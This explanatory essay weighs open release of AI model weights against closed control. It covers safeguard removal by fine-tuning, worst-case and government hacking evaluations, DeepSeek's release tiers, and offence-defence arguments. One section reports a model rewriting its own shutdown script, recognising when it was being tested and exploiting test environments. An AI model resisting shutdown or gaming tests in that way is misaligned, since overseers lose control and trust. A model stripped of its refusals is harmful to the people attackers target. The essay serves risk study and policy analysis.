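# Who should hold powerful AI models: open release or control by companies and governments

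## What a release gives away, and who decides

A company that has trained a large AI model can publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, or keep them private. Anyone can download a model with published weights, called an open-weight model, and anyone with enough computing power can run it and change it. If the company keeps the weights, the model is closed, and other people can use it only through a website or programming interface that the company controls. In late 2026 the strongest models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are closed. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI.

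Developers, governments and researchers have argued since 2019 over which models a company should publish and who should make the final decision. Control of unpublished models stays with a few companies and the governments that can command them, and a company that publishes a model gives up that control permanently.

### Weights, and why they copy so easily

A model's weights are numbers. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) prints the first ten from Meta's Llama 3 70b, which begin 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004, 0.0012. To run the model, a computer converts text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by the weights, adds up the products, and repeats the process until it has a list of numbers that stands for the next word. The program that does this for Llama 3 has fewer than 300 lines. Training searches for good weights, starting from random ones. It repeatedly feeds in text,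 compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the prediction closer. Fine-tuning, the further training that changes how an existing model behaves, follows the same steps but starts from finished weights, so it can cost far less.

The main expense is finding a model's weights, the numbers that are then stored in a file. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to the Taiwanese outlet TechNews in *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). That fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Howard points out that there is no technical way to release such a file to only one group, since anyone who receives it can pass it on.

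Running the file is harder than downloading it. The analyst firm RedMonk, in *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, calls K3 impractical to run locally because of its size. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is just as large. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights at a time. The machine still has to hold all of them in memory, though, and that takes a cluster of specialised chips. So not everyone who can download the largest models can run them at home, and the companies that rent out computing power have a larger role than the word "open" suggests.

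### Open-weight, open-source and hosted

People often call these models "open source", usually wrongly. In software, open source means that anyone may read, change and redistribute a program's source code. A model comes from more than code. *AI openness*, an OECD article, counts training code, documentation and training data among a model's parts, and a developer can release or withhold each separately. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that most frontier models marketed as open source come without their training pipeline or datasets. Somebody with only the weights can run and alter the model, but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it. The Stanford computer scientist James Landay therefore urges organisations that adopt such models to be cautious: "We might not know what's in there," he told Krywko (2026),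 in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

Open models can still come with licence conditions. Moonshot released K3 under a more restrictive licence than its predecessor, K2. But these licences are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, and Chinese military users allegedly used them anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites this case as an example of limited enforcement. RedMonk adds that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights at all. The rest of the argument therefore depends more on what a downloader can do than on what the licence allows.

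Hosted access means using a model through a service whose operator can monitor, limit and switch off that use. It is the only way to use a closed model, and open-weight models are usually available this way too, since the developer or a cloud company can run them for customers who lack the hardware. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own apps and programming interface on 23 October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. For those twelve days the model was in practice closed, because Moonshot controlled all access to it and could still have decided not to release the weights.

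### What changes hands

Someone who holds the weights can run the model where nobody else sees the questions or the answers. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company needs this privacy, but so does a fraudster.

The holder can also fine-tune the model without the developer's permission. Howard's example is Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model whose makers had tuned it to give the Chinese government's line on Taiwan and Xinjiang. Outside developers fine-tuned a version called Dolphin in about 0.03% of the original training time, and Dolphin described Taiwan as a sovereign state and reported the mass detention of Uyghurs. Many readers will approve of that change, but the same technique can remove measures against misuse that the developer trained into the model, such as refusals. Other safeguards, such as filters, run outside the model, and whoever sets up a new copy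 can leave them out. The model repository Hugging Face already carries thousands of variants with the safeguards deliberately removed, according to the Centre for Future Generations in *Can open weight models ever be safe*.

Changing a model's behaviour is somewhat slower when the model is large. Howard wrote in 2024 that a few hours on one modest computer could entirely change any model's behaviour, but that no longer holds for a model like K3. Tse and colleagues think the danger from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and skill. They also note that once one group has done the work, it can publish the result for everybody else to download. A company can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when it fine-tunes the model on harmless data for an ordinary purpose.

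Anyone who downloads an openly released model can keep their copy whatever the developer later decides, even if the developer goes bankrupt or the government changes.

The operator of a closed model can watch for patterns of abuse, trace them to an account and ban it. If researchers find a way around the safeguards, the operator can repair them for every user at once, and if the repair fails it can withdraw the model. It can also mark the model's output so that others can recognise it as machine-made. A publisher has none of these powers over the copies it has given away. It can issue a corrected version, but the correction reaches only those who choose to install it, and people who want the flaw will not. A closed operator has only a narrow view of what customers finally do with a model, as Tse and colleagues concede, but a publisher cannot see how its copies are used at all.

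A publisher therefore has to do its safety work before releasing a model's weights. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A developer that is unsure can also keep its model closed for now, since it can release the weights later but can't take them back.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

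Developers routinely released the weights of early language models. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for fear of spam and offensive output, then released it in stages of increasing size, with the full model out by November. It kept the successor, GPT-3, closed. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them to the public within about a week. Meta later published newer versions itself. DeepSeek, a Chinese company then little known abroad, released R1 in January 2025, around the time that the chipmaker NVIDIA briefly lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value. OpenAI released open weights again in August 2025 with gpt-oss. On 27 July 2026 Moonshot published Kimi K3, which came close to the best closed models in the company's own tests.

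*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each major open-weight model by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached its score. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro still ranked first among open-weight models, 93 days behind the closed frontier. Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, ranked first among American open-weight models, at 177 days behind. The order depends on the test. On tasks drawn from its own businesses, Amazon (2026) found that Ergo scored 65.4 and K3.1 Pro scored 58.6, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. Raschka's measure also excludes any models that the closed laboratories have built but not yet released.

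Readers of such rankings can easily miss how much depends on a single company. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its index on 27 October, the leading closed model scored 58 and K3.1 Pro scored 46, but Moonshot had not yet released K3.1 Pro's weights. The best models that anyone could download scored 32. Moonshot released the weights eight days later, raising the top score among downloadable models to 46.

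### Who decides

The developer decides first, and mostly alone. The Centre for Future Generations complains that the choice rests solely on the developer's judgment, with no shared standard to guide it. Commercial reasons weigh heavily. Three days after it unveiled K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing the weights lets other companies' data centres run the model for users. A developer's policy can also change quickly, so it would be unwise to plan on any company staying open or closed. At Amazon's 2025 conference, the head of its cloud business, Matt Garman, said of open-weight models, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." A year later Amazon gave away Ergo, saying that customers wanted control of their AI. Meta went from the open Llama models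 to a closed one, Muse Spark, and then promised to open that as well.

Governments have the most influence before a release and over companies in their own territory. The European Union, in its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, asks developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before they publish, because monitoring afterwards is so difficult. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models, though Özcan and colleagues find that they focus more on content control than on dangerous capabilities. Governments also fund developers. RedMonk describes an $8 billion Chinese state fund that helps support the companies behind several leading open-weight models. Governments have less control over weights published abroad. Within a week of K3's release, the White House floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models,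 which would restrict those companies but leave the weights available.

Few organisations can run a model of K3's size on their own machines, so a cloud company that declines to offer it, or monitors its use, limits who uses it and how. This control is only partial, because a customer who dislikes one host's terms can look for another, perhaps in another country, and anyone with a suitable cluster needs no host. By the day after the weights came out, Huawei had announced support for running K3.1 Pro on its own chips.

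The last group is the organisations that put models to work. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes how BOE, a Chinese maker of display panels, built its factory model on domestic open-weight models. A company that does this has to add its own filters, watch for misuse and install corrections, which the operator of a closed model would otherwise do. Outside evaluators, such as the government-backed AI safety institutes, can inform any of these parties but don't make the decisions themselves.

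### Two arguments that pull apart

The worry about misuse gives an argument for keeping powerful models closed:

1. Some people would use a sufficiently capable model to do grave harm, for instance by attacking computer systems or making a pathogen.
2. Once the weights are public, nobody can keep the model from those people, watch what they do with it, or take it back.
3. So developers should not publish the weights of a sufficiently capable model.

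The worry about concentrated power gives an argument for publishing them:

1. Whoever controls a sufficiently capable model has a large advantage over everyone who does not.
2. If the weights stay closed, that control belongs to a few companies and the governments that can command them, and everyone else uses the model on terms which those few can change.
3. Nobody should hold such an advantage without others being able to match or contest it, so developers should publish the weights.

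Neither worry is a fringe view. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern, because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse a release. Howard, among others, has argued against leaving AI in few hands, and a risk-management document by Tse and colleagues lists the diffusion of power among the benefits of openness.

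Both arguments depend on the operator's power to refuse service. The power that keeps a criminal off a hosted model also lets an operator, or a government pressuring one, cut off a rival firm or a foreign country. The suspension of Claude models in June 2026 showed that users of a hosted model can lose access to it. Identity checks and closer monitoring make misuse harder by giving the operator more knowledge of its users and more discretion over them. Publishing a model ends that discretion over criminals and rival firms alike. More capable models do not resolve the conflict, because they strengthen the first premise of both arguments.

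Still, easing one of the two worries does not worsen the other by the same amount. Publishing K3 spread power mainly to those who own or rent a data centre, and Moonshot alone chooses whether to publish its next model, so a release can disperse less power than its defenders hope. A closed model protects nobody if thieves copy the weights or attackers evade the operator's monitoring. The risk of misuse is no reason to keep a model closed if it adds nothing to what attackers can already do with existing models and tools, which has to be tested for each model.

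## Testing a model and comparing it with what people can already download

Before deciding whether to publish a model's weights, a developer has to find out how much harm a hostile person could do with them, and how much of that harm the same person could already do with models that are free to download. Companies and governments have devised tests for both, and in December 2026 DeepSeek used them as the basis of a rule for deciding which of its models to publish.

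### Testing the model an attacker would have

Developers of open-weight models used to report mainly how often a model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this describes the model as released, which a determined attacker will change first. The downloaded weights don't include the operator's filters, and further training can remove the refusals. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, trained gpt-oss in this way when their company was about to release it as an open-weight model. Its refusals fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general ability.

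A model's score as released can be badly misleading, as one biology test shows. The test asks long written questions about the stages of making a biological threat, and human experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer, which could be mistaken for a lack of useful knowledge. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further on biology, it scored higher than the experts.

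So the tester has to build and test the version an attacker would make, and how much to change depends on the attacker. To imitate someone who downloads the weights and runs them as they are, the tester only has to switch off the filters. Wallace and colleagues imagined a much stronger attacker, with machine-learning experts, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but still unable to train such a model from scratch. That sounds more like a government or a rich criminal group than a lone amateur, though amateurs can also use the altered model once such a group has published it.

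### OpenAI's worst-case study

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI wanted to know before release whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. Under OpenAI's internal risk rules, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

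For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on specialist material and on using a web browser, then ran four in-house tests. They compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It generally scored highest among open-weight models, but often narrowly. In outside tests with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

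The extra training improved the model's hacking very little. Wallace and colleagues used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text, and kept back the professional-level puzzles for the final test. On those, the model's improvement was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, which require a sequence of steps, every model scored 0% unless the testers gave it hints. The failures often had mundane causes, such as misjudging time limits, misusing tools, or dropping a promising approach too early.

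The biology and hacking results differ because most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. In the hacking tests, gpt-oss had never refused, and browsing rarely helped. Hostile training therefore shows testers the most when a model's refusals hide knowledge it already has.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. On most biology tests, OpenAI also found another open-weight model that already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, and it published the gpt-oss weights. OpenAI chose the tests, played the attacker and set the threshold, so this is a company's judgment of its own product, though an unusually detailed one. The method has stayed more useful than the result, which dates from August 2025, when OpenAI placed every model it had tested well below High in hacking. Wallace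 and colleagues expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High.

### An outside test with and without guardrails

An outsider can retrain a model only after getting the weights, which usually means after release. Outside evaluators can still test a hosted model with the operator's guardrails on and off, if the operator agrees.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is a recent example. DeepSeek commissioned it and paid a fee agreed in advance, but could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. The tests covered hacking, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They compared the model with its predecessor and three rivals, including Kimi K3 and OpenAI's closed GPT 5.6 Sol.

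The model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when the testers attacked the safeguards and adapted to its responses. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, depending on the area. In one test of loss of control, the model rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

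Concordia AI concludes that a less capable model is not always less risky to deploy. That is right for casual misuse, where someone who would give up at a firm refusal may get past a weak one. It is less convincing for a determined attacker, who will remove the refusals anyway and cares about what the model can do afterwards. Concordia AI tested the model through an interface and did not retrain it, so its figures without guardrails apply to an attacker who makes little effort, and the attacker in OpenAI's study would get more out of the same weights.

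### The risk that a release adds

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. If tests show that an altered model could help someone break into a company's network, that alone does not settle whether to publish the model, because the attacker may already be able to download a better one.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). It has six steps:

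1. Name the threat, including who would attack, whom, and by what means.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open models, given search engines, older software and closed models.
3. Work out which defences already exist against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk that remains.
5. Judge how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainties.

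They compared published studies of misuse with these steps and found most of the studies incomplete. For example, a study might show that a model gives out dangerous information without checking whether a search engine does too. Their own conclusions varied with the threat. They thought that open models at the time added little to the automated search for software flaws, but that open image generators had added a real risk of faked sexual pictures of real people.

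The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also judged open-weight models by their marginal risk in a July 2024 report. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out ever doing so. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

The NTIA's advice was sensible for the models of 2024, when the evidence was thin and open-weight models were poor at hacking. Even in August 2025, gpt-oss scored 0% in OpenAI's simulated networks unless the testers gave it hints. In July 2026, British and American government testers saw Kimi K3 complete an attack on a simulated company network from start to finish. The evidence that the NTIA wanted now exists, at least for hacking. The NTIA's reasoning still holds, because it made restrictions depend on evidence, but its 2024 conclusion does not cover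 the models of 2026.

The comparison also depends heavily on what counts as "already available". Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, and for biology also with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. This version represented the most an attacker could get out of a closed model, either by tricking it or by splitting a harmful job into innocent-looking parts. If attackers can usually do this, closed models belong in the baseline, and an open model of the same ability adds little. But the same release adds a great deal if the operators of closed models catch and ban most attackers. To find out which is true, a developer needs to know how well other companies' safeguards work in practice, which it cannot learn by testing its own model.

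### How far open models trail closed ones

Testers can also express the comparison as a capability gap, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Defenders who can use the best closed models have roughly that long to prepare before attackers can use a similarly capable model that no operator monitors.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured the gap in hacking ability between open-weight models and the most capable models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI chose because each may have been the leading open-weight model when it came out. One part of the study gave each model five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. AISI sorted the tasks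 by the experience a person would need: 18 required some technical background, 25 one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 three to ten years, and 8 more than ten.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model Anthropic had released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before V4-Pro.

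The other part used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which puts it just under seven months behind. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability. AISI gives more weight to the 70 tasks than to the simulated networks because it has fewer networks. It estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

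AISI also found the open models far cheaper on the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Safeguards had little effect on the tests. When V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI asked again.

If closed models improve in jumps, open models can stay only a few months behind while the difference in ability grows. That may have happened in 2026. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched all came out in February or earlier. In April two more closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI does not claim that open models will repeat those advances on the same schedule. Raschka's later figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from 3 December, measures general ability,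 so it does not show whether open models are keeping pace in hacking.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

AISI tested Kimi K3 together with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) while Moonshot still controlled all access to the model. They published the first results (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out.

The testers used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The model might only crash the program, or it might gain some control over the program's memory. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the program run any instructions. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model for hacking,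 scored 24%. K3 did not reach code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models reached it on 20 on average.

In "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models already on the market had done so before, with the best two succeeding in six and seven of ten attempts. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on.

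An attacker who can try again will care more about the single completion than the average of 17 steps. If K3 succeeds one time in ten and each run is independent, 22 runs give a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). This estimate is rough, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate below 1% or above 40%. The simulated network also had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a way in that its builders had put there on purpose. On a real network, repeated failures could expose the attacker, as Wallace and colleagues also point out about repeated attempts by gpt-oss.

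Under the six steps, the joint test is good evidence about the risk that K3 adds beyond that of GLM-5.2. It provides little evidence about existing defences, which the simulated network lacks, or about how easily defenders could adapt. Anyone who argues that Moonshot should not have published K3 because it is the best open-weight model at hacking needs separate evidence on those two points.

### DeepSeek's rule for publishing weights

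On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a twelve-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, its first document to set out when it would withhold a model's weights. The company says it remains committed to open weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the policy requires separate approvals for hosting a model online and for publishing its weights, so a model can be approved for hosted use but not for release.

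DeepSeek assesses each model in four domains: hacking, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, by which it means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), its testers have to answer three questions in order: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available for that form of release reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Any model that DeepSeek plans to publish must be tested without the guardrails of the hosted service.

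DeepSeek then assigns the model a tier in each domain by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and the leading models available only through a controlled service.

| Tier | Ability in the domain | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, protective measures, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
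| L3 | At or above the frontier | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the committee |

DeepSeek takes its red lines, the levels of risk it will not accept, from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026), an article from a Chinese news site, lists five red lines, each of which depends on where the model runs, who the threat comes from and which ability makes the harm possible. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that for L2 models DeepSeek also has to consider a staged release and should prefer protections that still work after publication.

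Tiers by domain make more sense than one overall rank, because a model can be mediocre in general and still lead in something dangerous. The policy is weaker on who decides. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes a committee of at least seven people from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, who may invite outside experts. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek keeps the staff who evaluate safety separate from those who manage releases. But it relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numbers and has not committed to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for a top-tier model, so outsiders would have to take an L3 decision largely on trust.

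It is also unclear whether the policy stands, because 观察者网 reported that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, the day after DeepSeek posted it. The scheme is still worth examining even if DeepSeek has dropped or is rewriting it, because any rule based on marginal risk will have the same difficulty.

### A baseline that rises with each release

If Moonshot had followed DeepSeek's rule in mid-July 2026, before Kimi K3's weights were public, K3 would have been an L2 model for hacking. The ExploitBench scores alone would have put it at that level. K3 scored 32%, above the 24% of GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model, but well below the leading American models. The result is the same on the simulated network, where K3 reached step 17, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the American models. Moonshot would have had to carry out a red-line analysis, apply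 protective measures and get a committee's approval.

On 27 July Moonshot published the weights of K3, which became the strongest open-weight model on this test. Suppose another company then finishes a model that scores 31%. In mid-July that model would have been L2. In August it is L1 because K3 has raised the baseline, so the company can publish it after an ordinary evaluation, even though it is no less dangerous than it would have been a month earlier.

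There is a good argument that this is exactly how a rule should work:

1. Anyone who wants a model that scores 32% on this test can already download one.
2. Holding back a model that scores 31% therefore denies attackers nothing they lack.
3. Holding it back also denies everyone else whatever is useful about it.
4. So the company should publish it.

The weak point is the second premise, which treats the score as the only thing that matters to an attacker. K3 needs a cluster of specialised chips. A model that scored 31% and ran on a single office computer would give far more people nearly the same ability, but it would still be L1. Models that perform equally well can also differ greatly in cost. In the AISI study, V4-Pro cost about a forty-fifth as much per task as the closed model it matched. Wallace and colleagues also note that their comparison of scores leaves out, among other things,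 how easy a model is to run and fine-tune.

A series of releases may be harmful even if each one is harmless by this reasoning. K3 raised the best open-weight score by eight points. Five more gains of that size would bring it to 72%, without anyone releasing a model much stronger than the one before. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, so that a series of small advances does not bring open models to a high or critical level of danger without anyone having decided that it should.

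The companies are also not equally careful, and the least careful of them sets this kind of baseline. A developer that publishes a strong model without testing it relaxes the rule for every competitor that uses a marginal comparison. The upper boundary also moves, because a model that equals the best closed models today is L3 but may be only L2 once the closed laboratories release something better.

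DeepSeek partly addresses the problem of a rising baseline. 程 reports that its risk estimates must record a model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one, and the red lines are meant to mark absolute levels of danger. But the models that a rising baseline lets through are L1 models, which do not have to undergo a red-line analysis.

Freezing the baseline at a fixed date would stop it from rising, but developers would later have to withhold models weaker than dozens already in circulation, which would be absurd. An absolute limit works better if it applies before the first model crosses it. Once a model that crosses it is openly available, attackers have what they need, and restricting later models achieves much less. This is a reason to concentrate the heaviest testing on any model that would raise the open-weight baseline in a dangerous domain, which is roughly what DeepSeek's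 L2 does. The decision about releasing such a model also partly determines what all later developers can release.

### How the tests go wrong

These comparisons depend on scores that can be badly wrong, and testers often get less out of a model than an attacker would. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Wallace and colleagues put far more work into gpt-oss but gave it fairly simple tools, although other researchers had already got better results by splitting an attack among several copies of a model. Wallace's team also trained gpt-oss on only a small amount of hacking material, which included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

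Underestimating what an attacker could do with a model makes the model look safer than it is. The effect on marginal risk depends on which model is underestimated. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the rival open-weight models, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with the rivals. That made the risk added by gpt-oss look larger than it was. A tester who put much more effort into retraining the old models than the new one would approve releases too easily.

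Limits on computing can have a similar effect. Testers cap the number of tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, because tokens cost money. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at its separate tasks and 100 million for each run in the simulated network. When it raised the first limit to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. That is reassuring about the gap, but less so about what a patient attacker could do. A full run in the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open V4-Pro, so an attacker could make 71 runs with the open model for the price of one with the closed model. But more attempts do not always help. When OpenAI had several copies of its altered model answer a biology question and took the most popular answer, the scores did not improve.

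A single benchmark can miss an ability. CAISI and UK AISI had to estimate K3's general hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so they report a wider margin of error for K3 than for other models. All 41 ExploitBench tasks concern one piece of software. K3 never reached the most serious stage of an attack on that benchmark, and someone who saw only those results could have judged it incapable of a complete attack. But it completed one in the simulated network. The two tests require different skills, and a company deciding on a release would want to see both.

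A result in one domain is poor evidence about another. OpenAI's biology training raised gpt-oss's biology scores, but its separate hacking training had almost no effect on hacking scores. DeepSeek's V4 Pro beat human baselines on some biology tests but did not lead in chemistry. AISI warns readers not to infer anything from its gap study about abilities other than hacking. Yet government testers have published far more detail on open-weight models' hacking than on their biology, perhaps because a simulated network is easier to build and describe publicly than a biological weapons test. People who cite "the gap" in general are usually relying on tests of hacking or of general ability.

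Concordia AI checked its records and found that DeepSeek's model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, especially in the tests of shutdown and misbehaviour. The 40% figure for rewriting the shutdown script may therefore be too high or too low, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The model also showed some tendency to look for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, though Concordia AI found few exact shortcuts. Because such shortcuts can inflate a score, OpenAI blocked the websites that carried solutions to its hacking puzzles.

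Finally, a test shows what people could do with a model on the day of the test, but people who download the weights can keep building better tools for it for years. DeepSeek's safety margin for L3 models could allow for such improvements, but the company has not quantified the margin.

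## Judging whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more

A company's security staff can download the same model weights as the criminals who want to break into its network. If the model can find weaknesses in the network, the staff can run it first and fix them. Whether a release makes people safer depends on which side can use the new ability faster and with fewer resources. Scholars of war call this the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending.

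### What tips the balance

After the dispute over GPT-2, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) applied the idea to published AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Researchers who had released similar text generators defended themselves with an argument from computer security, where people who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker and later tell the public. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the argument applied to AI and set out what it depends on.

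How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from other attackers, and whether they can use it. A publication may contain everything an attack needs, or the attacker may still need money, equipment and skill. The attackers who gain most are those who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Published weights especially help those who could not afford to train a model.

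Defenders also gain little from knowledge that they already had or can't apply. Beyond that, Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many more people would start work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how quickly and cheaply it can spread. The answers differ greatly between fields:

| What someone publishes | Does a good defence exist? | How does the defence spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Usually, often within weeks | By automatic update |
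| A way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Only giving up master keys | Lock by lock |
| A method for making a dangerous virus | For some viruses, but there is still no HIV vaccine | Person by person |
| A method for enriching uranium | No adequate one | Centrifuge plans don't help anyone build a bunker |

Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more depends heavily on how quickly each side can act. Suppose both sides get a new ability on the same day. The dangerous period is the time defenders need to find and fix the weaknesses it exposes, plus the time they need to spread the fix, minus the time attackers need to prepare. If the fix takes 30 days to develop and 60 to spread, and attackers need 20 days, the dangerous period lasts 70 days. Defenders who get the ability three months early can avoid it, but if the countermeasure takes two years, the same head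 start makes little difference.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that people often use AI to exploit social habits. For example, criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. The conclusion applies less well to hacking, because they thought digital systems were the easiest to repair. They also left out publication's benefits outside security, so a release could increase misuse and still be worthwhile.

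Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately excluded a common defence of publication, the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing or that it adds little to existing work. They wanted researchers to ask which decision the whole field should make. Marginal risk, and therefore DeepSeek's rule, depends on the comparison they excluded, between a release and what is or soon will be available elsewhere. A single developer needs that comparison to know what its own release would change. But a government setting a rule for every developer should ask what the whole field should do, because each release raises the baseline for judging the next one.

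### The dispute of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, while US officials were reportedly considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies, a large group of companies published a letter in defence of open weights. The signatories of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) included Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Besides an economic case about competition and dependence, they made an argument about security:

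1. Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and answer attacks.
2. When the weights are open, many separate teams can look for flaws and repair them.
3. Closed models can also be breached or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.
4. So prohibiting open weights is the wrong response to their risks.

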